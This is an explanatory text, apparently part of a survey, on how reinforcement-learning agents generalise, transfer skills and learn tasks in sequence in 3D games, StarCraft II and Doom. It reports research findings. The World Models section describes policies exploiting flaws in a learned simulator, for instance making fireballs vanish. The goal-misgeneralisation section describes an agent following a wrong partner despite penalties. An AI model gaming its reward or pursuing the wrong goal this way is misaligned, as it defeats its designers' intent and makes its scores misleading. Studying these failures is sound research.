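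With two goals, guessing succeeds about half the time. The first agent had to guess in long corridors because the coloured block had dropped out of its 12 frames before the agent reached the end. Better training could not have fixed this. The LSTM agent's decline is more informative, because an LSTM can in principle store one colour for any number of steps, but this one had learned to do so only over roughly the distances it encountered in training.

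In a harder task, agents had to compare the colour patterns in two rooms. The plain memory agent was right 99.0% of the time on 500 training maps, but only 69.3% of the time on 500 maps with new patterns. The version with feedback scored 100.0% and 91.8%. Because the training scores were almost equal, only the tests on withheld maps showed that the plain memory agent had largely memorised the patterns.

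Results were similar in randomly generated mazes. In one task, the LSTM agent and the feedback agent both succeeded in 88% of episodes on the training mazes. The LSTM agent's success rate fell to 61% on new mazes of the same size and 39% on larger ones, while the feedback agent's fell to 72% and 63%. Scores on the training mazes kept rising after scores on unseen mazes had stopped improving.

These test scores are somewhat inflated because, for each training run, Oh and colleagues saved many versions of the network and reported the ten that did best on the unseen maps. A fair estimate would need a third set of maps not used in the selection. They selected versions this way for every design, so it affects the comparison between designs less.

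### One network for thirty tasks

In the experiments described so far, each agent learned one kind of task. In 2018 DeepMind released DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that share the same controls and visual style. They include navigating mazes, playing laser tag, following written instructions and taking tests borrowed from psychology. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single network on all 30 tasks, with no input identifying the current task.

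IMPALA divides the work between many actors, which play the game, and a learner, which updates the network. By the time a recording reaches the learner, the network has usually changed, so the recorded actions come from a slightly outdated policy. The learner corrects for this by giving each step the weight

ρ = min(1, π(a|s) / μ(a|s))

where μ is the probability that the actor's policy gave to action a in situation s, and π is the probability under the current policy. If the actor chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.2, the step counts for 0.4. An action that has become more likely counts for 1. The system could process 250,000 frames a second, and in about ten hours it reached a level that A3C, an earlier actor-critic method, approached only after seven and a half days.

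To combine tasks with different scoring systems, Espeholt and colleagues put each score on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%:

min(1, (agent − random) / (human − random))

In one maze task, random play scores 4.1, a person 54.0 and IMPALA 31.1, so IMPALA's normalised score is (31.1 − 4.1) / (54.0 − 4.1) = 54%. Capping each task's normalised score at 100% prevents a very high score in one task from hiding failures in others. The best IMPALA agent averaged 49.4% over the 30 tasks, compared with 23.8% for A3C. Thirty agents, each trained on a single task with IMPALA's method, averaged 44.5%.

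Espeholt and colleagues take the last comparison as evidence that learning one task helped with others. But the best agent also had its learning settings tuned by population-based training, and the specialists did not. Without that tuning, the shared network averaged 46.5%, only two points above the specialists. The benefit was clearer on some individual tasks, such as following random written instructions, where the specialist scored −49.9 and the shared network 66.8.

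Only two DMLab-30 tasks have separate training and test versions, so the benchmark provides limited evidence about withheld conditions despite its size. In one, the agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the test pairs objects with rooms in combinations that never occurred in training. On the human scale, the shared network scored 58% on this test and the specialist 90%. On the other, which involves rewards that depend on much earlier actions, they scored 3% and 9%. The specialists did better on both, although the shared network did better overall, but two tasks are too few to support a general conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2019) lists a later setting for DeepMind Lab that lets researchers run levels meant for evaluation rather than training.

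The specialists had their largest advantage on an outdoor task with a single fixed map, where they scored 34.7 against 12.2. An agent that plays only that task can memorise the map.

### StarCraft II mini-games and the relational agent

When Vinyals and colleagues introduced their StarCraft II platform in 2017, none of their agents could win a full game against the easiest built-in opponent. So they also supplied seven mini-games, each covering one part of the game on a small map with frequent rewards. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues trained agents on these mini-games with IMPALA's method.

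Their relational agent divides what it sees into an 8-by-8 grid and compares each of the 64 cells with all the others, using the same kind of weighting that the Minecraft memory agents apply to earlier frames. An ordinary convolutional layer compares only neighbouring cells, whereas the relational layers let a soldier in one corner directly influence how the network interprets an enemy in another. A control agent had extra convolutional layers in place of the relational ones.

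| Mini-game | Grandmaster | 2017 agent with LSTM | Control agent | Relational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a soldier to a beacon | 28 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Collect minerals with two soldiers | 177 | 104 | 187 | 196 |
| Find and defeat scattered enemies | 61 | 44 | 61 | 62 |
| Defeat groups of roaches | 215 | 98 | 295 | 303 |
| Defeat zerglings and banelings | 727 | 96 | 602 | 736 |
| Gather resources | 7,566 | 3,351 | 5,055 | 4,906 |
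| Build up a force of soldiers | 133 | 6 | 120 | 123 |

The relational agent beat the grandmaster's average score on four mini-games, though by less than 2% on two of them. It lost clearly at gathering resources, which requires investing in workers early for a later return. The control agent had nearly the same scores on six of the seven mini-games, so most of the improvement since 2017 did not come from the relational layers. Zambaldi and colleagues credit a better algorithm and longer training, among other changes. The grandmaster was a single player, while each agent practised one mini-game for up to 10 billion steps.

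All these scores come from the mini-games the agents trained on. To test generalisation, Zambaldi and colleagues took agents that had learned to collect minerals with two marines, the game's basic soldiers, and tested them with one to ten. An agent that treated marines as separate units should send each to a different part of the map and collect more. The best relational agent generalised better than the control, but results varied widely between training runs and the advantage shrank with larger networks, so the researchers reached no firm conclusion.

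Box-World, a two-dimensional puzzle in which keys open boxes that contain other keys, gave a much clearer result. After training on puzzles that needed at most four boxes, the relational agent solved over 88% of those that needed six, eight or ten. The control agent solved 5% of the six-box puzzles and none of the longer ones. When a puzzle required a combination of key and lock that had never been part of a solution in training, the relational agent succeeded 97% of the time and the control agent 13%. Matching keys to locks is the kind of comparison the relational layers make. Directing ten marines also involves dividing up the work, and comparing pairs of map cells may help less with that.

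### Winning without seeing the battlefield

Another StarCraft II benchmark required almost no generalisation. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a separate agent controls each soldier in a small battle against the built-in AI. SMAC has 14 scenarios, and by 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) examined how much those agents needed to observe.

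Researchers trained policies that received only two facts: which soldier they controlled and how many steps had passed. These policies couldn't react to events, so they could only learn which action to take at each step. On four scenarios, one widely used algorithm did as well this way as when it could see the battlefield. Across two algorithms, at least one blind policy learned to play well in 10 of the 14 scenarios.

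The explanation is the same as for the Brute, which got high scores in Atari games by replaying actions. Each SMAC scenario started with the same soldiers in the same places, and the battle unfolded in much the same way each time. Agents trained with full vision may have used what they saw, but Ellis and colleagues could predict a trained network's value estimates from the time alone, with an error of only 5 to 10% for most of an episode.

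Their replacement, SMACv2, makes three changes:

- It draws the types of soldier at random for every battle.
- It varies the starting positions. Some battles place the two sides as mirror images, and others surround the agents' team.
- It gives each type of soldier its real sight and attack range, where SMAC used the same figures for all.

A fixed schedule of actions no longer works in SMACv2, because an agent doesn't know in advance what type of unit it will control or where the enemy will be. Policies that couldn't see the battle failed on every map. Agents that could see it did reasonably well when the sides were equal, but rarely won when 20 units faced 23.

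In SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues draw units with the same probabilities in training and testing. The test therefore gives agents new combinations of units, but never a unit type that was absent from training.

A harder version also tests cooperation. Only the soldier that first spots an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle, even if others come close. With six soldiers against five, agents nearly solved several maps when all of them could see every enemy in range, but under the restriction they struggled to win even a modest share of battles. They had not learned to tell one another about targets through their own movements.

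### XLand: generating the tasks as well as the levels

Mazes and battles can vary endlessly while the goal stays the same. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D environment from DeepMind that generates goals as well as worlds. Each world has its own terrain, with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. There are up to three players, each with a goal. The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so it can fairly be tested on new ones.

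Goals are built from simple conditions such as being near an object, holding it, or seeing another player. A goal can offer several options, each a list of conditions that must all hold at once:

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

Here φᵢⱼ is 1 if condition j of option i is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent". An agent that stands near the yellow sphere with empty hands and an opponent in view fails the first option, where the values are 0 and 1, but meets the second, where both are 1. Its reward for that step is 1. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent tries to satisfy its goal for as many steps as it can.

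Training on a fixed mixture of these tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. The researchers therefore used a program that kept choosing new tasks to suit the agents' current ability, and each generation of agents began by learning from the previous one. They judged progress by percentiles because an agent can have a good average score and still fail some tasks completely. If an agent's tenth percentile is zero, it scores zero on at least a tenth of the tasks.

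The final agent earned some reward in every withheld task that a person could solve, though this can mean satisfying the goal for a few of the 900 steps. It also played versions of hide and seek and Capture the Flag, neither of which was among its 700,000 training games. This is much broader generalisation than a new maze requires, but Capture the Flag in XLand consists of placing cubes on a coloured floor, so its objects, controls and individual conditions were already familiar to the agent.

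Hand-designed tasks exposed further limits. The agent sometimes built a ramp to reach a higher floor, but failed when it needed several ramps. In another task, it fell into a chasm it could not escape. No training world had contained such a trap, so it had never needed to avoid one.

Stooke and colleagues also let the agent train on new tasks for 100 million steps, which took about half an hour on their computers. Its scores often rose sharply, while networks that started from scratch frequently learned nothing in that time.

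XLand 2.0, the successor to XLand, tests whether an agent can work out new rules without retraining. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes this environment and an agent called AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. In XLand 2.0, objects can turn into other objects under certain conditions. For instance, a task might require a purple pyramid that appears only when a black cube touches a yellow sphere. The task can show such rules to the agent or hide them partly or completely.

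AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not, so it can experiment in the first trial and use what it found in the next. The researchers report that it adapted to withheld tasks about as quickly as people did. Its network stays frozen throughout, so this is a zero-shot test in the sense used here. The improvement from one trial to the next matters more than any single score. A hypothetical agent that earns 20% of the possible reward in its first trial and 80% in its fifth must have learned something about that particular task, whereas one that earns 80% every time may have been given an easy task.

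### The effect of a first-person view

An agent's viewpoint can also affect how well it generalises. DeepMind researchers trained an agent in a simulated 3D room to find every object in a set on instruction, but to lift only some of them. In the test, it could also lift the objects it had only been trained to find. Agents with a first-person view generalised better in this kind of test than agents that looked down on a flat grid from a fixed point.

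One likely reason is that a first-person view makes different situations look more alike when the agent acts. An agent about to lift an object sees it straight ahead, whatever the object is and wherever it stands. In a view from above, the same action can take place anywhere in the image. The first-person agent also sees each object from many distances and angles as it moves, which gives it more varied examples without extra objects. Results from two-dimensional games such as CoinRun may therefore be a poor guide to how many levels or objects an agent needs in 3D.

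### Following the wrong leader

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent in a 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It is rewarded for each correct sphere and penalised for each wrong one. The order changes between episodes, and nobody tells the agent what it is. During training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order.

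The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully, avoiding obstacles and receiving repeated penalties. Its observations included these penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop. But following had always led to reward in training, so the agent had never had to learn what to do when following led to penalties.

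A conventional test on withheld levels would have missed this. Suppose the researchers had generated 1,000 new worlds with different terrain, spheres and orders, and put an expert partner in each. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" would lead to the same path in every world, so an agent with either goal would get the same score, and the generalisation gap could be zero. Adding more worlds would not help, because each would still contain an expert partner.

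A test has to break the link between the partner and the correct order to tell the two goals apart. Shah and colleagues did this by changing the partner. In Pong, Blüml and colleagues similarly stopped the opponent's paddle from following the ball. Both groups first had to suspect which regularity the agent was relying on, and testing on generated levels that preserve that regularity would not have revealed it.

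## Transfer experiments: reusing a trained agent on a new task

An agent that fails a new task may still have learned something that helps it master the task later. To test this, researchers take a network trained on one task, called the source, fine-tune it on another, called the target, and compare it with a network that learns the target task from scratch. In 3D mazes and StarCraft II, starting from a trained network has sometimes made learning much faster, but for many pairs of tasks it has made little difference, and for some it has slowed learning.

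### Measuring the benefit

Transfer was still a recent idea in reinforcement learning when Taylor and Stone surveyed the field in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009). Researchers usually compare a network already trained on another task with one trained from scratch. They look at the networks' scores before any training on the target task (the difference is called the "jumpstart"), the time they take to reach a chosen score, and their final scores.

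In an invented example, a Doom agent that has learned to find health packs must learn to hunt monsters. The table compares its score with that of an agent trained from scratch.

| Training steps on the target task | From scratch | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 million | 10 | 35 |
| 4 million | 20 | 50 |
| 6 million | 35 | 55 |
| 8 million | 50 | 58 |
| 10 million | 60 | 58 |

The transferred agent starts 15 points ahead and reaches 50 points in half the time, but finishes 2 points behind. If the experiment had stopped after 4 million steps, it would have shown the transferred agent 30 points ahead, with no sign that it would later fall behind. Some researchers summarise the whole curve as the ratio of the two agents' average scores during training. Here the averages are 46 and 30, so the transferred agent's average is 153% of the other agent's, despite its lower final score.

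None of these figures includes the training needed to learn to find health packs. *Transfer between RL tasks* (2021) distinguishes between reusing a source network that already exists, where only the training time on the target task matters, and training one specially to speed up the target task, where both stages count. If the source training took 6 million steps, for example, the transferred agent would need 10 million steps in total to reach 50 points, compared with 8 million for the agent trained from scratch. If a second target task also saved 4 million steps, the combined saving of 8 million would exceed the 6 million used in source training, which is one reason researchers also study longer sequences of tasks.

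### Frozen columns in 3D mazes

Researchers began to study transfer between 3D environments with deep networks in 2016. *ViZDoom Competitions* cites an empirical study that Chaplot, Lample and Salakhutdinov presented at a workshop that year. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) tested a new network design on 3D mazes and simpler games.

Their design addresses two drawbacks of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning overwrites the old weights, so the network can lose its earlier skill. And if the old weights suit the new task badly, training first has to undo them. A progressive network keeps the old weights and adds new ones:

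1. A first network, or column, learns the source task.
2. The researchers freeze its weights.
3. They add a second column with random weights. Each of its layers above the first receives the output of the layer below it in both columns.
4. Training on the target task changes only the second column and the side connections that lead into it.

In simplified form, a layer of the new column computes

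hᵢ = max(0, W·hᵢ₋₁ + U·gᵢ₋₁)

where h is the new column's output, g is the old column's, and training sets the weights W and U. Suppose a unit receives 2 from its own column with weight 0.5, and 3 from the old column with weight 0.4. It outputs 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2. If the old column's signal turns out to be useless, training can reduce the 0.4 to zero, and the unit then outputs 1.0. The old column still works exactly as before. The price is size, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of columns. Someone also has to tell the network which task it faces, so that it uses the right column.

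Rusu and colleagues used eight levels of a 3D environment called Labyrinth. The agent gained points for apples and strawberries and lost points for lemons and mushrooms. Some levels were corridors full of fruit, some were open rooms with good and bad items, and others were mazes with apples only at the dead ends. The table gives average scores during training as a percentage of the scores of a network trained from scratch, and includes the Atari games for comparison.

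| Method | Labyrinth, mean | Labyrinth, median | Atari, mean | Atari, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 88% | 85% | 41% | 21% |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 235% | 112% | 133% | 110% |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 185% | 108% | 96% | 95% |
| Progressive network, two columns | 491% | 115% | 132% | 112% |

The progressive network's mean in Labyrinth was 491%, but its median was only 115%. A few very large gains can produce a gap this wide. For example, five hypothetical pairs of tasks with results of 100%, 105%, 115%, 130% and 2,005% would have the same mean and median. A result like 2,005% is easy to reach when the network trained from scratch scores almost nothing. Rusu and colleagues saw the advantage mainly on the harder levels, where the other methods struggled. On the simplest fruit-filled corridors, every agent learned quickly, so there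 was little to gain from transfer.

The third row shows how much of the benefit came from transfer, because it tests a network whose first column had learned nothing. The mean in Labyrinth still reached 185%, so the extra column helped even without earlier experience. Learned features raised the mean much further, but the medians differed by only seven points.

For each setting in these experiments, Rusu and colleagues ran 25 training jobs with different random seeds and learning settings, and reported the average of the best three. A researcher who ran only one or two jobs might see a smaller benefit, or none.

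Retraining only the output layer gave even worse results, because the items to collect changed from level to level and the frozen image layers could not learn to recognise new ones. Freezing these layers is standard practice in image recognition, where networks trained on large photo collections are often reused as feature detectors, but a maze agent's image layers had learned only the features its own level required.

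### From a simplified StarCraft II to the full game

The Labyrinth levels all belonged to the same environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning*, instead wrote a source task by hand that takes little compute to run. Their "Thought-Game" reduces StarCraft II to rules about resources, buildings, production and combat, in 923 lines of code plus the data on units.

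The two bases stand at the ends of a short line of squares. When a player attacks, its army moves one square per step, and each step represents nine seconds of the real game. Armies that meet on a square damage each other according to their numbers and types of soldier. If an army reaches the enemy base and no defenders remain, it damages the buildings. The opponent receives new soldiers on a schedule instead of running an economy. They arrive faster at higher difficulty levels, and the opponent attacks once it has more than 50.

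The agent trained in the Thought-Game against increasingly difficult opponents and was rewarded only for the final result. It learned to gather resources, construct buildings, produce soldiers and then attack. Liu and colleagues copied its weights into an agent for the full game and continued training against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. This second agent won about half its games at the start, so the general order of play had carried over. Its win rate then rose to 99%.

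After the Thought-Game, the agent tended to keep soldiers at home. In the full game, it learned to attack as soon as it had produced its first soldier, a tactic known as a rush. Training in the full game also replaced its mild preferences among many actions with strong preferences for a few that beat this particular opponent.

Starting from scratch was far harder. In one version, the full game supplied observations that the Thought-Game lacked. After 10,000 episodes there, the transferred agent won 96% of its games and an agent trained from scratch won none. But an agent that has never won receives very little guidance from a reward that depends only on the result. An earlier StarCraft II project had avoided this problem by starting against weaker built-in opponents, and its agent reached a 93% win rate. That comparison is fairer, and it still favours transfer:

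| | Earlier project | Thought-Game and transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the level-7 opponent | 93% | 99% |
| Training time | 94.5 hours | 1.08 hours |
| Training steps | 22.68 million | 1.45 million |

The step count includes training in the Thought-Game, so it covers both stages of learning. It leaves out the human work. Three programmers and a StarCraft expert spent three days writing the Thought-Game, which Liu and colleagues count as 72 hours. They compare this with the fastest earlier methods, which took about 24 hours per training run. For N runs, their approach saves time if

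72 + N < 24N

which holds from the fourth run onwards. They did more than 100 runs themselves, because researchers have to try many settings. Somebody who needed only one trained agent would lose time. The agent also used ready-made sequences of commands, such as selecting a worker and then placing a building, that the earlier project had already learned, and the 1.08 hours do not include that work either.

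Liu and colleagues tested how closely a simplified game (the Thought-Game) should follow the full one. They built four versions, starting with combat alone and then adding logistics, production and resources. Each addition made the Thought-Game harder to learn but made the full game easier to learn afterwards. Changing how much damage soldiers did had little effect, which suggests that the agent had learned how the rules fit together rather than particular values.

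In the full-game task, the agent could build only two types of combat unit and no second base, and the two players' bases were always in the same places. It beat a novice 5–0 and a player in the game's Gold league 4–1, but both had agreed not to block the entrance to their base with buildings, a tactic the agent had never met in training. Liu and colleagues also trained agents for the other two races, but each needed its own Thought-Game. Transfer made it quick to train a new specialised agent, but that agent's skills remained narrow.

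### Training inside a learned model of Doom

A program can also learn a substitute for the game from recorded play. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, did this for a Doom scenario called Take Cover, in which monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to avoid them. Its reward is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The scenario counts as solved when the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes. The method works as follows:

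1. An agent acting at random plays 10,000 episodes of the real game.
2. One network learns to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second, recurrent network learns to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the chosen action, and to predict whether the agent will die. This network is the world model.
4. A tiny policy with 1,088 weights trains entirely inside the world model. An evolutionary search tries many sets of weights and favours those that survive longest.
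5. The finished policy plays real Doom without further training.

The world model assigns probabilities to several possible futures, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. One common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at τ = 1, that chance rises to about 16% at τ = 1.3 and falls to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

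Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between episodes after the ± sign.

| Temperature in training | Score in the world model | Score in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
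| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost every episode in the world model to the end, but it did no better than random play in real Doom. The simulated monsters never fired at this setting, so the policy could survive without learning to dodge.

In early experiments, policies also exploited subtler flaws in the world model. One learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it disappear, which was not possible in Doom itself. The world model had learned only from random play, and its predictions became unreliable in situations that random play seldom produced. The search rewarded any policy that reached such situations and survived longer there. The policy also received the recurrent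 network's internal state as an input, whereas a human player cannot see the internal state of Doom's engine. This access made the flaws easier to find.

More randomness made these tricks less reliable. At τ = 1.15, fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game, and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Real Doom was easier, so a policy that could handle these conditions scored higher there than in training. At τ = 1.30, the model was so difficult that the policy learned less, although its results in real Doom varied much less between episodes.

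The best policy's 1,092 steps also beat the 820-step average of the leading entry on a public leaderboard. This is good evidence that skills learned in an imperfect copy can carry over to the real game. The experiment doesn't show how much training the copy saved, because Ha and Schmidhuber did not train the same policy directly in Doom. Random play lasts about 210 steps per episode, so the 10,000 recorded episodes amount to roughly 2 million steps in the real game. Choosing the best temperature also required tests in the real game, because the temperature that scored highest inside the world model scored lowest in Doom.

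Recordings of random play covered most of what happens in Take Cover, but much less of what happens in StarCraft II. Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of world model to StarCraft II, and agents trained in it did poorly. They suspected that a random player never reaches most of the situations that matter, and that a method for compressing natural images was poorly suited to the game's map layers. They twice used the trained agent to collect new recordings and rebuilt the model, but this did not solve the problem. The Dreamer agents later had more success with learned world models in Minecraft.

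### Why a source task helps or hurts

Transfer between two tasks can work better in one direction than in the other. Rusu and colleagues tested this on altered versions of Pong, measuring how much the network trained on the new task relied on each layer of the old one. A network learning ordinary Pong could reuse all the image layers from a version with visual noise. In the opposite direction, the new network had to relearn some image filters, probably because those trained on clean images could not handle noise. Tyo and Lipton, in *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, likewise found that the benefits of transfer varied greatly and often differed between the two directions.

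Dosovitskiy and Koltun found a similar asymmetry when they moved agents between Doom mazes without further training. The agent trained in the complex maze did far better in the simple one than the agent trained in the simple maze did in the complex one. In both cases, training with more variation prepared the agent better for the other task.

Some parts of a skill can carry over while others have to be learned again. When Rusu and colleagues flipped Pong horizontally, the column trained on the flipped game reused the old image filters, since the ball looked the same. But the old layer that turned the positions of the ball and paddle into movements was mostly useless, because left and right were swapped.

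Atari games with less in common produced more mixed results. Progressive networks learned faster than networks trained from scratch on 8 of 12 target games and more slowly on two, while ordinary fine-tuning helped on only five. Networks that combined old and new image features did best, and those that relied completely on old ones did worst. Rusu and colleagues suggest that poor results may occur because old features lead training quickly to a mediocre solution that small adjustments cannot improve, or because they make the agent just competent enough that it stops exploring.

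With some methods, transfer may usually harm performance. Sabatelli and Geurts, in *On the Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, moved three kinds of Q-network between tasks and found that most transfers made performance worse. Their tasks were not 3D games, and Rusu and colleagues used an actor-critic method, so the difference in results could be due to the learning algorithm or the choice of tasks.

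Keeping most of a network can work well when the main change is in the controls. *From Video Game to Real Robot* (2019) tested this in Doom by giving agents a new set of actions to learn. Replacing the output layer of a trained network cut learning time to almost half that of training from scratch. Unlike the changing fruit in Labyrinth, a new set of actions doesn't require the agent to recognise new objects. But the benefit varied widely between source networks, so results from transferring only one network may reflect that network more than the two tasks.

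## Lifelong learning: one agent, many tasks in sequence

In lifelong learning, also called continual learning, one agent learns a series of tasks while researchers keep testing it on all of them. Transfer experiments usually end when the agent has learned the second task, without testing whether it can still do the first. Ideally, a lifelong learning agent retains its old skills and uses them to learn new tasks faster. Experiments in Doom, DeepMind Lab and StarCraft II have produced several ways to preserve old skills, but there is much less evidence that preserving them helps an agent learn later tasks.

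### Why networks forget

A network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights. When it trains on a second task, each update changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, even if performance on the first gets worse. Researchers call this loss of skill catastrophic forgetting.

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, distinguish forgetting from a conflict between tasks, such as learning to drive on both the left and the right. They trained networks on three DeepMind Lab tasks in three ways, with the same total experience of each task. They trained a separate network on each task, one network on all three at once, and one network on each task in turn, in a repeating cycle. The table gives scores averaged over all of training.

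| Training | Exploring for objects | Collecting objects in rooms | Puzzle with keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per task | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
| All tasks at once | 32.4 | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| One task after another | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |

One network could handle all three tasks, and it gained slightly from learning them together. Its scores fell only when it learned the tasks one after another, so the cause was forgetting rather than conflict between the tasks. IMPALA had avoided this problem by training on 30 tasks at the same time, which a lifelong learner can't do because it can play only the current task.

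### Measuring forgetting and transfer

Suppose an agent learns to collect health packs, then to shoot monsters, then to cross a corridor full of pits. In this invented table, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches a fully trained specialist.

| After training on | Health packs | Monsters | Pits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health packs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Monsters | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
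| Pits | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on task i, and N the number of tasks. Average final performance is the mean of the last row:

(1/N) · Σⱼ R(N, j) = (0.3 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.63

Forgetting is the average drop between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence. It leaves out the last task, which the agent has had no time to forget:

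(1/(N − 1)) · Σⱼ [R(j, j) − R(N, j)] = [(0.9 − 0.3) + (0.8 − 0.7)] / 2 = 0.35

A negative value means that later training improved the old skills, which researchers call backward transfer.

Forward transfer requires a comparison with networks that learn each task from scratch. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *COOM*, a Doom benchmark, compare average scores during training. Let Aⱼ be the agent's average while it trains on task j, and Bⱼ the average of a network that starts from scratch. Suppose A is 0.55 for monsters and 0.58 for pits, and B is 0.40 and 0.60. Then forward transfer is

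(1/(N − 1)) · Σⱼ (Aⱼ − Bⱼ) / (1 − Bⱼ) = (0.25 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.10

The comparison leaves out the first task because the agent had learned nothing before it. Here the agent was quicker to learn to shoot monsters than a new network would be, and slightly slower to learn to cross pits.

An agent that stops learning after its first task forgets nothing, so low forgetting alone doesn't show that an agent can learn many tasks in sequence. Researchers have tried four main methods that should reduce forgetting while still letting the agent learn new tasks. The agent can store finished skills in separate networks, replay old experience while it learns, limit changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or reserve part of its network for each task.

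### Stored skills in Minecraft

In *A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft*, Tessler, Givony and colleagues (2016) trained separate Q-networks on short tasks in single rooms, such as walking to an exit, picking up a block or breaking a door. Almost all the networks reached close to 100% success. The researchers then froze them to use as skills and trained a controller that could either take a single action itself or hand control to a skill for several steps.

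The controller learns as an ordinary Q-network does, except that one decision can cover k steps. Its training target is

rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ·max Q(sₜ₊ₖ, a′)

where a′ can be an action or a skill. Suppose a skill takes five steps to reach a door, each step costs 0.1, and the controller's best estimate at the door is 10. With γ = 0.99, the target is −0.49 + 9.51 = 9.02. A single update thus carries information about the door back five steps.

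One test used two connected rooms. The agent had a skill for leaving a room, but the first room's exit looked different from the one it had trained on.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-network after 39 rounds of training | 50% |
| Navigation skill alone, without further training | 68% |
| Controller with the skill after 1 round | 73% |
| Controller with the skill after 39 rounds | 76% |

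The skill alone beat a network trained on the two rooms, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training. Learning when to use the skill added about eight percentage points. But the 39 rounds don't include the time spent training the skill.

In a harder test, the agent had to get past obstacles, pick up a block, break a door and put the block down in a third room. It received a positive reward only after completing the whole sequence. Controllers with four stored skills succeeded in 85% to 94% of attempts, depending on the version, while an improved Q-network without skills did not solve the task. That network solved it when given extra rewards for exploration, but needed far more training. The final controller used skills for about 20% of its decisions. The skills fitted the new rooms imperfectly, and the controller had learned to correct them with single actions.

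Keeping a separate network for every skill takes more memory as skills are added, so Tessler and colleagues also trained one network to imitate all four, a method called distillation. The distilled network was somewhat less skilled. Its success rate at placing a block, for example, was 78.5%, compared with 100% for the original network. The controller still did slightly better with the distilled network than with the four originals (94% against 91%), but that difference is within the variation between runs.

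These results are good evidence that an agent can combine old skills in a longer task, but they don't show that it can build up a collection of skills by itself, because the researchers chose practice rooms that matched the parts of the final task and trained every skill in advance. They list learning skills during the main task as future work.

### Replaying old experience

CLEAR, the method that Rolnick and colleagues propose, needs only one network. It stores a sample of the agent's past play, and half of every training batch comes from that store. Because an older policy chose the stored actions, CLEAR applies the same correction as IMPALA. It also penalises the network for moving away from its earlier behaviour in the stored situations. The penalty on the policy is

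Σₐ μ(a) · log(μ(a) / π(a))

where μ(a) is the probability the network gave to action a when it played that step, and π(a) is the probability it gives now. Suppose it used to go forward with probability 0.8 and turn with probability 0.2, and now gives each 0.5. The penalty is 0.8·log 1.6 + 0.2·log 0.4 = 0.19. If the probabilities had not changed, it would be zero. A similar penalty applies to the predicted return.

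On the three DeepMind Lab tasks, CLEAR scored 31.4, 8.0 and 18.1 when it learned the tasks one after another. These scores are 88% to 97% of what a network achieved when it learned all three at once, compared with 53% to 57% without CLEAR. When it could store only 5 million of the 900 million frames, CLEAR did nearly as well, though it forgot a little more.

Replaying old tasks could leave too little practice for new ones. To test this, Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth task at different points in the cycle. CLEAR learned it equally well early and late, so the network remained able to learn. In this experiment, CLEAR preserved old skills, but they did not accumulate, because more practice on the other three tasks did not improve its performance on the fourth.

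### Eight tasks in Doom

COOM (Continual DOOM) compares all the remedies except stored skills. Tomilin and colleagues built eight scenarios, in which the agent shoots stationary monsters, walks up to them with a chainsaw, runs away from monsters, crosses a corridor of pits, stands on platforms to avoid lava, collects health kits, delivers weapons, or presses switches to stop the ceiling from crushing it.

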